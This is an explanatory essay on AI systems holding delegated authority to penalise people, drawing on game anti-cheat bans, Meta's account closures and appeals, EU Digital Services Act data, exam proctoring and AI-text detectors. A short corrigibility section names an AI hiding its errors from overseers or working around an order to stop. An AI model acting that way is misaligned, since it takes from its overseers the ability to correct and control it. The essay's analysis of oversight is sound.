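# Should AI systems hold delegated authority to sanction or correct humans?

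## What does it mean to give an AI authority over people?

Delegated authority is the power to make decisions about other people, given by someone who holds that power and can take it back. Employers give it to managers, sports leagues to referees, and states to police officers and tax inspectors. Organisations now also give a good deal of it to software that removes posts and locks accounts, reports students for suspected cheating, rates and deactivates workers, and helps governments issue penalties. Whether AI systems should hold such authority, and on what terms, is a question for political philosophy, law and AI safety research.

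A ban from an online game illustrates the parts of delegated authority. Valve, which runs the PC games store Steam, polices online games with an automated system called Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC). When a player joins a protected server from a computer with recognisable cheat software on it, VAC bans the player from that game's protected servers. The ban is permanent, and Valve's own support staff cannot lift it. Valve also won't tell the player which program triggered the ban, according to its *I've been VAC banned*.

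Five steps lie behind that ban:

1. Making the rule. Valve decided that any third-party modification designed to give one player an advantage counts as a cheat.
2. Detecting a possible breach. VAC regularly checks the game files of connected players.
3. Judging the case. VAC looks for the signatures of known cheats, a signature being a pattern that identifies a program. A match is enough.
4. Imposing the sanction. VAC applies the ban itself.
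5. Hearing the appeal. Nobody on the support desk has the power to do this. If a ban turns out to be mistaken, it comes off automatically.

Each step can be automated or left to a person, independently of the others. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to submit their content moderation decisions, with reasons, to a public database. The submission format in the European Commission's *API and Schema* has one field for whether detection was automated (yes or no) and another for whether the decision was automated (fully, partially or not). In the specimen entry, an outside body with "trusted flagger" status reports the content, no software detects it, and software makes part of the decision.

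Platforms filed 3.8 billion decisions in 180 days and described 43 per cent of them as fully automated, according to a 2026 count in the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. The most common restrictions applied to pieces of content, so these figures do not show how many people were punished. A platform may fully automate the removal of a post, but the Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms to make those decisions by automated means alone.

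### Sanctions, corrections and the people involved

A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes on a person for breaking a rule, such as a VAC ban, a fine, a suspension, a failed exam or a dismissal. A correction overrules or redirects what a person does, without necessarily penalising them. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) gives the example of Meta's virtual world Horizon, where the company put a four-foot boundary around each avatar. The boundary stops users from pushing their avatars up against other people's, without penalising them for trying. A chatbot that refuses a request also corrects the user without penalising them.

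Correction is often milder than sanction, but software that corrects people by making an act impossible takes away their choice to break the rule. A person who faces a fine can still decide that breaking the rule is worth the money. Sometimes that person is right, because the rule is bad or its makers never thought of the situation.

The principal is the person or institution for whom the AI enforces rules, here Valve. The subject is the person whose conduct the AI judges, here the player. A reviewer is a human who checks the AI's output before or after it takes effect. A player who receives an ordinary VAC ban has no reviewer they can reach.

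Delegated authority also has a scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a manager who may assign employees their duties. The employees should follow an instruction even if they think another task would be more efficient, because deciding that is the manager's job. But the manager's authority may not extend to tasks that are dangerous or immoral. An AI in the manager's place would have the same limits, because a principal cannot delegate more authority than it has.

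### Power and the right to it

VAC keeps banned players banned, but that doesn't settle whether Valve has the right to ban them this way. For Lazar, having power over someone means at least being able to get them to do what they otherwise would not, whether by changing their prospects, their options, or what they believe and want. Automation can increase this power without any change to the rules. If a $100 parking fine reaches one offender in ten, an offence costs $10 on average. If software catches everyone, an offence costs $100, even though the fine is the same. Lazar's own example is a leased car that shuts down automatically after a missed payment and stays off until payments resume, which gives the lender more power over the debtor without increasing the debt.

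Legitimacy is the right to exercise power over people, which is different from being able to exercise it or having people accept it. Philosophers call a state a de facto authority when people generally obey it because enough of them believe it has the right to rule, even if that belief is false. Max Weber and other theorists outside philosophy often call such a state "legitimate" anyway, which causes misunderstandings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from Lea Brilmayer that shows why acceptance is weak evidence of legitimacy. If the chair of a board proposes a meeting time and asks for objections, the members' silence counts as consent, but it wouldn't if a window washer made the same proposal. Silence counts only when the person asking already has the standing to ask. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether the millions of users who have never objected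 to a platform's enforcement software have consented to it.

Lazar asks three questions about any exercise of power: what it is for, how it is used, and who uses it. A good answer to the first does not excuse a bad answer to the others. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple decided how contact-tracing apps on their phones would weigh privacy against public health. Lazar argues that they may have weighed the two correctly, but that the decision was still not theirs to make. He uses the word "legitimacy" only for the question of how power is used. In the wider sense of a right to exercise power, legitimacy also covers who uses it.

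VAC's purpose is easy to justify, since few players want to lose to cheats. Its procedure is poor because it gives banned players very little contestability, meaning the practical ability to learn the reasons for a decision, dispute it and have it changed. Valve has a respectable claim to decide the terms on game servers. That claim would be weaker for a service people depend on for their income or news because, as Lazar argues, the more an institution matters in people's lives, the more the authority to govern it should come from them.

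### Four levels of delegation

An AI can take part in a decision without making it. Four levels cover most arrangements.

| Level | What the AI does | What is left to a person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flags a possible breach | Investigating, judging, deciding | Software that scans employees' messages for breaches of company rules |
| 2 | Recommends an outcome | Deciding | COMPAS, a risk score used in US bail decisions |
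| 3 | Decides, subject to human review | Confirming or reversing the decision | Facebook and Instagram accounts that close at a set number of strikes |
| 4 | Decides finally | Nothing in the individual case | VAC bans |

A flag is an AI output indicating that a person may have broken a rule, before any sanction. Like a doctor's diagnosis, it gives its reader a reason to believe something, but nothing happens to the person flagged until somebody acts on it. COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and the court then decides on bail. Detention before trial is not strictly a sanction, because no court has yet found the defendant guilty, though the defendant may experience it as one.

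The third row relies on Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), which says that people make the final decision on appeals against account closure. But the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a ruling by the body Meta set up to review its moderation, reports many complaints that even the appeals seemed to involve no human. If those users are right, their cases belonged in the fourth row. For VAC, "finally" means finally for the player. Valve can rewrite the program or switch it off, so the authority is still delegated.

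A system that only makes recommendations may in practice make the decisions. Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues (2025), in *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)*, describe how officials who work with such systems often become supervisors, reviewing the algorithm's proposals instead of working out their own answers. A reviewer with two minutes per case, for example, has little to go on except the recommendation. Overruling it takes more effort than clicking to agree, because the reviewer has to explain why, and a reviewer who overrules it wrongly will have to answer for the mistake alone. The reviewer also never meets the people the system passed over.

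Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, made part of the decision even earlier, when it had to choose between different definitions of a fair score. Lazar points out that this choice affects thousands of cases in many jurisdictions, and that no single official had that much influence over bail without going through legislatures or courts. Each judge can still disagree with the score, but none of them chose what it measures.

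Deference means treating an AI's output as settling a question instead of judging the question oneself. It is hard to detect from how often a reviewer agrees with the system. Suppose a system flags 100 people, five of whom did not break the rule (false positives). A careful reviewer upholds 95 of the flags, and a reviewer who defers upholds all 100. Both agree with the system at a high rate, and they differ only in how they treat the five people flagged by mistake. To learn how much authority a system really has, one therefore has to find its mistakes and check whether reviewers corrected them. The difference also matters legally, because several laws attach special rights to solely automated decisions, which have no meaningful human involvement, and a reviewer's signature does not show that the involvement was meaningful.

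### Three kinds of system

People call very different systems "AI". Fixed-rule software, such as VAC's signature matching or a counter that closes an account after a set number of strikes, follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance.

A trained classifier learns statistical patterns from many past cases, which its developers supply with the answers attached, instead of following such a list of instructions. It uses these patterns to score new cases, and people choose the score at which it raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more breaches but also flags more innocent people.

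A language-model agent runs on a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can read a written policy, apply it to a new case and give its reasons in ordinary prose. It can also close a user's account if its operator has connected it to the right tools. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (March 2026) reported that Meta had begun testing enforcement tools built on such models.

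A system's authority does not depend on how sophisticated it is. VAC is at the top of the scale even though its method is simple, while a language model that drafts advice for a moderator is near the bottom.

Many objections apply to all three. Lazar notes that scholars were writing about automated power without due process well before the recent progress in machine learning, and ignoring a person's appeal is no better when the program behind the decision is simple. Other objections depend on the type of system. When the rules are fixed, the objection is usually to whoever wrote them, and Lazar allows that such software may be only a tool, so that the subject is under the power of the people who installed it. Each decision also has a definite reason, even if the principal keeps it secret, as Valve does. A classifier's decision may have no reason that anyone could state as a rule, because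 it rests on a resemblance to earlier cases that even the developers may be unable to describe. Lazar raises the possibility that the most inscrutable models cannot meet the standards of fair procedure.

A ban on "harassment" needs interpreting, and a language-model agent that interprets it case by case is also doing some of the rule-making, whether or not its principal meant to delegate that. Such an agent might even hold power in its own right. Lazar argues that a system very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could have done otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control, even if it is neither conscious nor morally responsible. Lazar thinks ChatGPT and Claude fairly clearly qualify. That conclusion seems hasty for an enforcement agent, because its principal can retrain or withdraw it at will. But the principal can control the agent as a whole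 and still have very little control over any one of the thousands of decisions it makes in a day.

### Corrected from one side, correcting on the other

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown by its legitimate overseers. An AI is not corrigible if it hides its errors from them or works around an order to stop.

Accepting human correction is simplest for an AI when the only humans involved are its overseers. An AI that enforces rules has a principal, who may correct it, and subjects, whom it corrects. Either may tell it that it has made a mistake, possibly in the same words. If it gave way to every subject who objected, it could enforce nothing. But if it listens only to its principal, subjects have only the protection the principal has chosen to provide.

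Procedural standards can narrow that gap. Lazar argues in *Lecture I* (2024) that when a power-holder must follow such standards, the people under that power hold some power in return, because they can force the power-holder to respect the limits. A subject with a working right of appeal can therefore correct the AI indirectly, through a reviewer whose ruling it has to accept. This arrangement is harder to maintain when the same person both controls the AI and is subject to it, as when the administrator who can switch off an office's monitoring system is also an employee whose messages it scans.

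## How do online platforms let AI punish their users?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, closes billions of accounts every year, according to Oversight Board member Michael McConnell in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. Even one billion a year is more than 30 every second, so software has to make nearly all these decisions. McConnell thinks many of the closures are legitimate, but many others come without explanation.

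Other large platforms have broadly similar systems. Meta's is unusually well documented because the Board examined it in its June 2026 ruling on an account closure.

### Finding a violation

The simplest method is matching. When moderators have confirmed that an image breaks the rules, the platform computes and stores a hash of it, a string of digits that serves as a fingerprint. It then compares the hash of each new upload with the stored ones. Some hashes barely change when a person crops or compresses the image, so the edited copy still matches. Like VAC's search for known cheats, matching finds only what somebody has already identified. It also ignores context, so a clip of a terrorist attack matches whether it appears in a propaganda post or a news report.

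Classifiers can assess new material, and a platform can set more than one threshold so that the same classifier decides some cases and only flags others. If a classifier estimates the probability that a post contains nudity, the platform might automatically remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.6 and 0.95 to a reviewer and leave the rest alone.

A language model can also weigh several details of a case together. Meta says its AI detected a fake website for a sporting goods shop from the combination of a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Meta also uses language models to take posts out of the review queue when it is "highly confident" that they break no rule, according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. If another user has reported such a post, the complaint may end without a person reviewing it.

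### From a removed post to a closed account

When Meta removes a post, it may also put a strike on the account, which counts towards later penalties. According to the Oversight Board, this depends on the severity and context of the violation. Most violations earn no strike if the post is more than 90 days old, but for more severe violations the limit is four years. Strikes expire after a year. Penalties grow as strikes add up, but how they grow differs by platform.

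| Stage | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| First strike | Usually a warning | Usually a warning |
| Further strikes | Loss of features, then suspensions of increasing length | Bans on live broadcasting, of increasing length |
| Threshold reached | Permanent closure | Permanent closure |

Meta sets separate thresholds for severe and ordinary strikes. It closes accounts that reach either one "at scale", without the individual assessment it gives to the most dangerous cases.

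Instagram's intermediate penalty, a ban on live broadcasting, is weak. Only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, so the ban has no effect on most people with small accounts. The next penalty they notice may be losing the account. In the Board's case, Meta barred an account with more than 70,000 followers from live broadcasting ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but its owner kept posting abuse. The Board suggests that Meta could instead temporarily stop such users from posting, which would at least restrict what they were doing wrong.

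Users also have trouble finding out how close they are to a penalty. One of Meta's pages says that a 30-day ban on creating content may follow five strikes, while another says ten.

### Closure after a single violation

Meta can skip the strikes and close an account after one violation that it considers "egregious". Examples include child sexual exploitation, content that creates a genuine risk of physical harm, and illicit activity involving high-risk drugs.

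The owner of the account in the Board's case had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The account was close to the strike threshold but hadn't reached it, and Meta's experts closed it because of the threats. The Board agreed with them but found that Meta gives its reviewers little guidance beyond broad factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", so two reviewers could reach different decisions on the same facts. McConnell adds that it is unclear what separates a "severe" violation, which earns a strike, from an "egregious" one, which ends the account.

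People made the decision in that case. Many of the users who sent the Board more than 750 public comments believed that software alone had decided their own cases. Many said that Meta had accused them of child sexual exploitation when they had never posted anything of the kind. These comments are weak evidence, because a guilty user would write the same thing. But *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* (Knowles, 2026) reports that four account holders told a Chicago television station that Meta had wrongly accused them of "child endangerment", and that some of them got their pages back. That suggests at least some of the accusations were false.

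A strike system gives users several chances to notice that something has gone wrong. If a platform punishes users after one violation, a single false positive is enough to punish an innocent user, and in these cases the accusation may be among the worst anyone can face.

A platform can also punish the wrong person even when its software classifies a post correctly. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had hijacked them. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells her case from a New York Times investigation published in July 2026. If the hackers posted the material, a more accurate classifier would not have helped her.

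### Meta's move to AI-first enforcement

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years. It promised to move to "AI-first enforcement" only where the new systems had consistently done better than the existing ones in all its tests. People would still write the rules and evaluate the systems. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages.

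Meta also published results from early tests. AI caught more than twice as much content that violated rules on adult sexual solicitation as people did, and its mistake rate was over 60 per cent lower. A system for detecting fraud found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. User reports of impersonated celebrities and other prominent people fell by 80 per cent.

The solicitation result is the most informative because it covers both missed violations and mistaken enforcement. The fraud result leaves out how many honest messages the system stopped. The fall in impersonation reports is good for the people impersonated, but it doesn't show how many genuine accounts Meta closed in the process.

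By June, Meta had replaced human reviewers with language models for about half of review requests, and it was aiming for 90 per cent or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). Meta told the newspaper that its models made 13 per cent fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10 per cent more violations.

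The first number is hard to interpret without the human error rate. If reviewers get 100 decisions in 1,000 wrong, the models get 87 wrong, but if reviewers get 10 wrong, the models get about nine wrong. The number is also an average, and some groups of users may do worse under the new system. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the AI often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed. In *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, Heer (2026) quotes a Guardian passage describing "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

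Employees whose colleagues have just lost their jobs may judge the replacement harshly. But they were talking about particular languages and difficult cases, while Meta was talking about an average, so both may be right.

### Who decides the appeals?

Meta's promise that people make the final decision on appeals against account closures is hard to square with what some users have experienced.

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. Meta never told her which post was the problem, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let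 humans review appeals.

Constantin reports that a Meta spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied to the New York Times with the same figures of 13 and 10 per cent. Roberts added that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had asked about. This is a fair defence of the new models, but it concerns the original bans and leaves open who or what refused the appeals.

A person may well have read Hanson's appeal during that week. This seems less likely for Jasmine Ault, a Toronto resident who lost a 20-year-old Facebook account in September 2026, six months after Meta's promise. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026), citing press reports, states that within minutes of appealing she learned that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again. Perhaps software rejects some appeals at once and people decide only the rest. Meta's statement would then be true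 of the appeals that reach a person, but it would protect far fewer users than it seems to.

These cases can't show how common automated refusals are, since people whose appeals went well rarely contact a newspaper. Meta could resolve much of the doubt by telling each user whether a person decided their appeal. The Oversight Board wants platforms to disclose automation's role in reviews and penalties. It also considers an appeal ineffective if the platform only reruns the same automated process on the same inputs.

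Some people have reached a human reviewer through their connections or prominence. The threatened journalist complained to Meta employees she knew. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta staff on LinkedIn, but had no success until the New York Times intervened. After a court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally in Brazil's 2026 presidential election, the company said its measures included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Meta can therefore provide quick human review, at least for a small number of accounts.

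Even a quick reversal can come too late. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, at the height of a national day of action. Wallace reports that the account was down for about 90 minutes and that its administrators were locked out for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of activity. The next day it said that its network security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in bursts, and that its automated protections had wrongly taken the account down.

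### What an error rate below 0.1 per cent means

Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that appeared on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). That could be up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion pieces of content.

A user whose post has disappeared needs to know what share of removals were wrong, which is the number of mistakes divided by the number of removals rather than by all posts. Suppose Meta removed 1 billion of 100 billion posts, 100 million of them wrongly. One removal in ten would be a mistake. If it removed only 200 million posts, 100 million of them wrongly, half would be mistakes. In both cases, mistaken removals would make up 0.1 per cent of all posts.

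Even a platform that deleted one post in every thousand at random would wrongly remove slightly less than 0.1 per cent of all content. Nearly all of its removals would be wrong, because nearly all posts are harmless. Meta's systems are surely much better than random deletion, but this figure can't show that. Meta presents the figure as data on "enforcement precision", although in statistics precision normally means the share of removals that were correct.

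The figure also measures mistakes per piece of content, whereas strikes penalise the person who posted it. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, someone who posts 20 times a day, or about 7,300 times a year, would have about seven posts wrongly removed in the year before the first strike expired. That is a worst case, because Meta puts its error rate below 0.1 per cent and not every removal earns a strike. But mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across users. A classifier that wrongly removes one permissible photograph of a nude will probably remove similar ones, so a photographer who specialises in them could collect several strikes without breaking a rule.

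Software faults can also affect many users at once. In late 2025, a bug at Meta more than doubled the number of false positives for what the company calls a very brief period.

### What European users can do

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users three procedural rights. Article 17 requires a platform to give reasons when it restricts a user's content or account. Article 20 requires an internal complaints system in which qualified staff supervise the decisions. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified independent body without going to court, although the body's decision does not bind the platform.

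Platforms don't always comply with the Digital Services Act. Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most commonly that platforms had restricted accounts, content or services without properly explaining why, according to Notebookcheck. The regulator has opened 26 proceedings. Fines under the Act can reach 6 per cent of a company's global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

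The 43 per cent of decisions that platforms described as fully automated come to about 1.6 billion in six months. In the first half of 2025, 99 per cent of platform decisions enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Act therefore mostly gives people procedural rights against rules that private companies wrote.

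Since the Act took effect, users have contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and the platforms have reversed 30 per cent of these, almost 50 million. That rate covers only contested decisions, so it does not show how often platforms are wrong overall. PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* treated an earlier figure as an overall error rate. TikTok and Meta had reversed 35 per cent of 16 million contested removals, and the article concluded that more than a third of the platforms' initial decisions were unjustified.

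Users choose which decisions to contest, and people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users contest 20,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 6,000. That is 30 per cent of the contested removals but 0.6 per cent of all removals.

The real error rate could still be well above 0.6 per cent, because some users with a good case never appeal and platforms reject some appeals that should succeed. It could also be lower, if the platform reversed some correct decisions. To find out, someone would have to carefully re-judge a random sample of all decisions, contested or not.

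Users contest only a small minority of decisions. Even if all 165 million complaints had come in the six months when platforms filed 3.8 billion decisions, users would have contested just over 4 per cent of them. But the reversals matter to the people concerned, and platforms reversed almost 50 million of their own decisions because users complained.

### Appeals Centre Europe

One of the independent bodies under Article 21 is Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. Its staff ask the platform for the disputed content and judge whether the platform followed its own rules. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* gives these results for the year to March 2026:

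| Subject of the dispute | Disputes within scope | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

Users sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, most of them outside its scope. Platforms supplied the content in fewer than 3 per cent of the remaining 5,000 or so cases. Meta did so in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, and sometimes sent the text of the user's profile instead, which was little help.

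If a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default. It made 7,378 such decisions across all types of dispute, 72 per cent of its total. They are procedural, so they aren't findings that the platform was wrong. They also may not help the user, since the platform can ignore them.

The 35 per cent reversal rate for suspensions is a poor guide to suspensions in general, because users chose which cases to bring and platforms supplied the evidence in only a few of them, possibly the ones that were easiest to defend. Still, some suspensions were plainly mistaken. TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech over a post, but the Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted the decision.

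Account closures based on strikes are also harder to review than single posts. The Centre asks for the last post that led to the suspension. But if a platform closes an account at the tenth strike, and any of the first nine was a mistake, the account should have stayed open, so a reviewer would need the whole record to judge the closure properly.

The Centre does not take disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so a European in Rodney's position would have two reasons to expect a refusal. Users with eligible cases wait 65 days on average for a decision, which is a long time for a business that depends on its account.

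### Harm left up

Weak enforcement also harms people. The Centre's reversal rate was highest for content that platforms had left up, reaching 70 per cent for posts reported as hate speech. Campaigning organisations brought many of these disputes and chose the posts, so the rate overstates how often platforms wrongly reject ordinary users' reports. Even so, most of the posts stayed up. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from three such organisations and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

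The journalist in the Oversight Board's case faced death threats and took security measures that restricted her personal and working life. Meta did not promptly review either of the bullseye posts. The Board thought this delay was also unfair to the man who posted them, because earlier penalties would have given him more chances to change his behaviour.

In early 2025 Meta lifted some restrictions on speech and limited its automated systems to looking for the most serious violations, leaving lesser ones until a user reported them, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. This should reduce false positives, but it leaves more of the reporting to the people under attack. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta's lax community standards have led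 to increased harassment*. Meta's own reports show roughly stable levels of violating content in most areas. The two findings may be compatible, because comments that Meta now permits no longer count as violations.

Some harms also happen too quickly for a person to review the case first. In sextortion, a criminal threatens to publish someone's intimate images unless the victim pays or sends more. In three months, Meta removed over 1.8 million accounts it suspected of sextortion, about 20,000 a day (Meta, 2026). If each account had stayed open until a person checked it, the criminals could have kept threatening their victims. That is a good reason to let software act immediately, but its decision doesn't have to be final. Locking an account cuts off the extortionist as quickly as deleting it does, and a locked account can still be restored.

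## What happens when AI accuses students?

Schools and universities rarely let software punish a student outright. Usually the software flags a student, and a member of staff investigates and decides. In principle, this protects students much better than Valve's system protects players, but how well it works depends on how often the flags are right and what staff do with them.

### Exam proctoring

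Proctoring software monitors students who take exams at home. One common product, Proctorio, runs inside the student's browser and looks for several kinds of behaviour:

| Source | What the software looks for | Possible innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: gaze | Head and eye movements | Looking away to think |
| Camera: faces | No face, a second face, leaving the room | Bad lighting, a flatmate walking past |
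| Microphone | Unusual sound levels | Traffic, a crying baby |
| Screen and keyboard | Leaving the exam page, copying and pasting, resizing the window | A pop-up, a slip of the hand |

Proctorio lets the teacher decide how much each signal counts. It also compares each student with the group average and gives each recording a suspicion level from 0 to 100. By default, 60 or more counts as high. A high level means the student behaved unusually, which a student with a tic may do in every exam.

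After the exam, the teacher receives the recordings with the suspicious moments marked, watches some of them and decides whether to report anyone. The university then puts the allegation to the student, considers the reply and decides on a penalty. Respondus Monitor, another proctoring product, lists the most suspicious recordings first. A teacher with 200 recordings and one free afternoon will probably never open those at the bottom of the list.

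*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of whether Proctorio catches cheats. The researchers gave a mock exam to 30 computer science students at the University of Twente. They asked six students to cheat, preferably by technical means, and five to act nervously. The other 19 behaved normally. Proctorio flagged none of the six cheats. Staff who reviewed the recordings without knowing who had cheated caught one of the six and suspected one honest student.

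Several of the students who cheated had used a virtual machine, a program that simulates a second computer inside the first. The researchers then adjusted Proctorio's settings solely to expose the students they knew had cheated, but three of the six still went undetected. The reviewers found whole recordings so boring that they all ended up skipping between marked moments. Bergmans and colleagues compare the software to a placebo because most of the students believed it would deter cheating.

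Six cheats are too few to measure a detection rate. Software that catches a third of all cheats would miss all six about 9 per cent of the time. These students also had far more technical skill than most. But Proctorio flagged none of the honest students either, including the nervous ones, so the test provides no evidence that it accuses people at random.

A larger study, *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022), examined Respondus Monitor's reports on 357 students at the University of Louisville. Students with darker skin received an average of 6.07 flags per exam, compared with 1.91 for those with medium skin tones and 1.19 for those with lighter skin. Much of the gap came from flags for a missing face, which the software raised almost six times as often for darker-skinned students as for lighter-skinned ones. Women with the darkest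 skin were flagged most.

The researchers also watched the 298 recordings that were still available. They found no significant difference between the groups in apparent cheating or in how often students moved out of view. Students with darker skin were somewhat more likely to have the light behind or beside them, but the researchers doubt that this explains such a large gap. They saw possible cheating in only 12 recordings, and the software had marked eight of those as low priority.

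The study covers one version of one product, from autumn 2020, and doesn't show whether any teacher accused a student because of a flag. In Louisville's official records, the software's output supported an accusation of cheating in only three cases and was never the main evidence. However, instructors had told Yoder-Himes and colleagues that teachers often rely on such software to identify cheating and rarely report suspected cases to the university. If those teachers act on their suspicions themselves, their students may be penalised without a hearing.

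Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student at VU Amsterdam, had trouble getting into her online exams because Proctorio did not recognise her face. Being kept out of an exam is a correction rather than a sanction, but it can harm a student just as much. She complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which in December 2022 found enough grounds to suspect discrimination and gave the university ten weeks to refute it (Erasmus Magazine, 2022). The university had not disclosed how long other students took to log in, and an external investigation for Proctorio remained unpublished.

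This arrangement helped Pocornie because she could not have examined the software herself. The university did eventually answer her claim, and in October 2023 the Institute ruled that the software had not discriminated against her, since the login problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. But the university had taken seven months to deal with her complaint, and the Institute attributed that delay to racial discrimination, according to Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*. In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam apologised and promised to review its complaints procedures. The ruling covers only Pocornie's case, so it doesn't show that the software recognises all faces equally well.

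### Why most flags can be wrong

Even when software makes few mistakes, most of the students it accuses can be innocent. Suppose students cheat in 2 per cent of 10,000 exams, and the software flags 90 per cent of those exams and 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 180 exams correctly and 490 wrongly.

| | Exams | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Student cheated | 200 | 180 |
| Student did not cheat | 9,800 | 490 |
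| Total | 10,000 | 670 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags, or about 27 per cent, are correct, so nearly three out of four accused students did nothing wrong. A teacher who knows that the software catches 90 per cent of cheats may mistakenly think that a flagged student is 90 per cent likely to be guilty, confusing the chance that a cheat is flagged with the chance that a flagged student cheated.

The calculation is easier to extend using odds. Before the software runs, the odds that a student cheated are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. A flag is 18 times as likely for a student who cheated as for an honest one (90 per cent against 5 per cent), so it raises the odds to 18 to 49, which is again a probability of 27 per cent.

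The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common cheating is. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a detector that catches 95 per cent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. If AI wrote 1 per cent of the essays, about 16 per cent of the flags are correct. If AI wrote half of them, 95 per cent of the same detector's flags are correct. A lower false positive rate helps just as much. If the exam software wrongly flagged one honest student in 1,000 instead of one in 20, it would accuse about ten innocent students instead of 490, and 95 per cent of its flags would be correct.

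### Detectors of AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text estimates from the style whether a language model wrote an essay. Unlike a plagiarism checker, which can show the teacher the passage that the student copied, it provides no original that the teacher or student could check the result against.

Early detectors often relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a language model finds it to predict the next word. Text from language models tends to be predictable, but so does text by people with a limited vocabulary. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of the essays as AI-generated, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors made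 few errors on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds.

To test whether vocabulary was responsible, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average false positive rate fell to 12 per cent. When ChatGPT simplified the words in the American essays, the rate rose from 5 to 57 per cent. Having an AI rewrite an essay could therefore help a student who wrote it unaided avoid suspicion.

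The sample was small, and most of the detectors were built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The best detectors have improved a great deal since. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested versions from June 2026 on 495 passages that established authors had written before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) reports that GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from before ChatGPT in applications to an American master's programme, and that there was no evidence of a higher error rate for international applicants.

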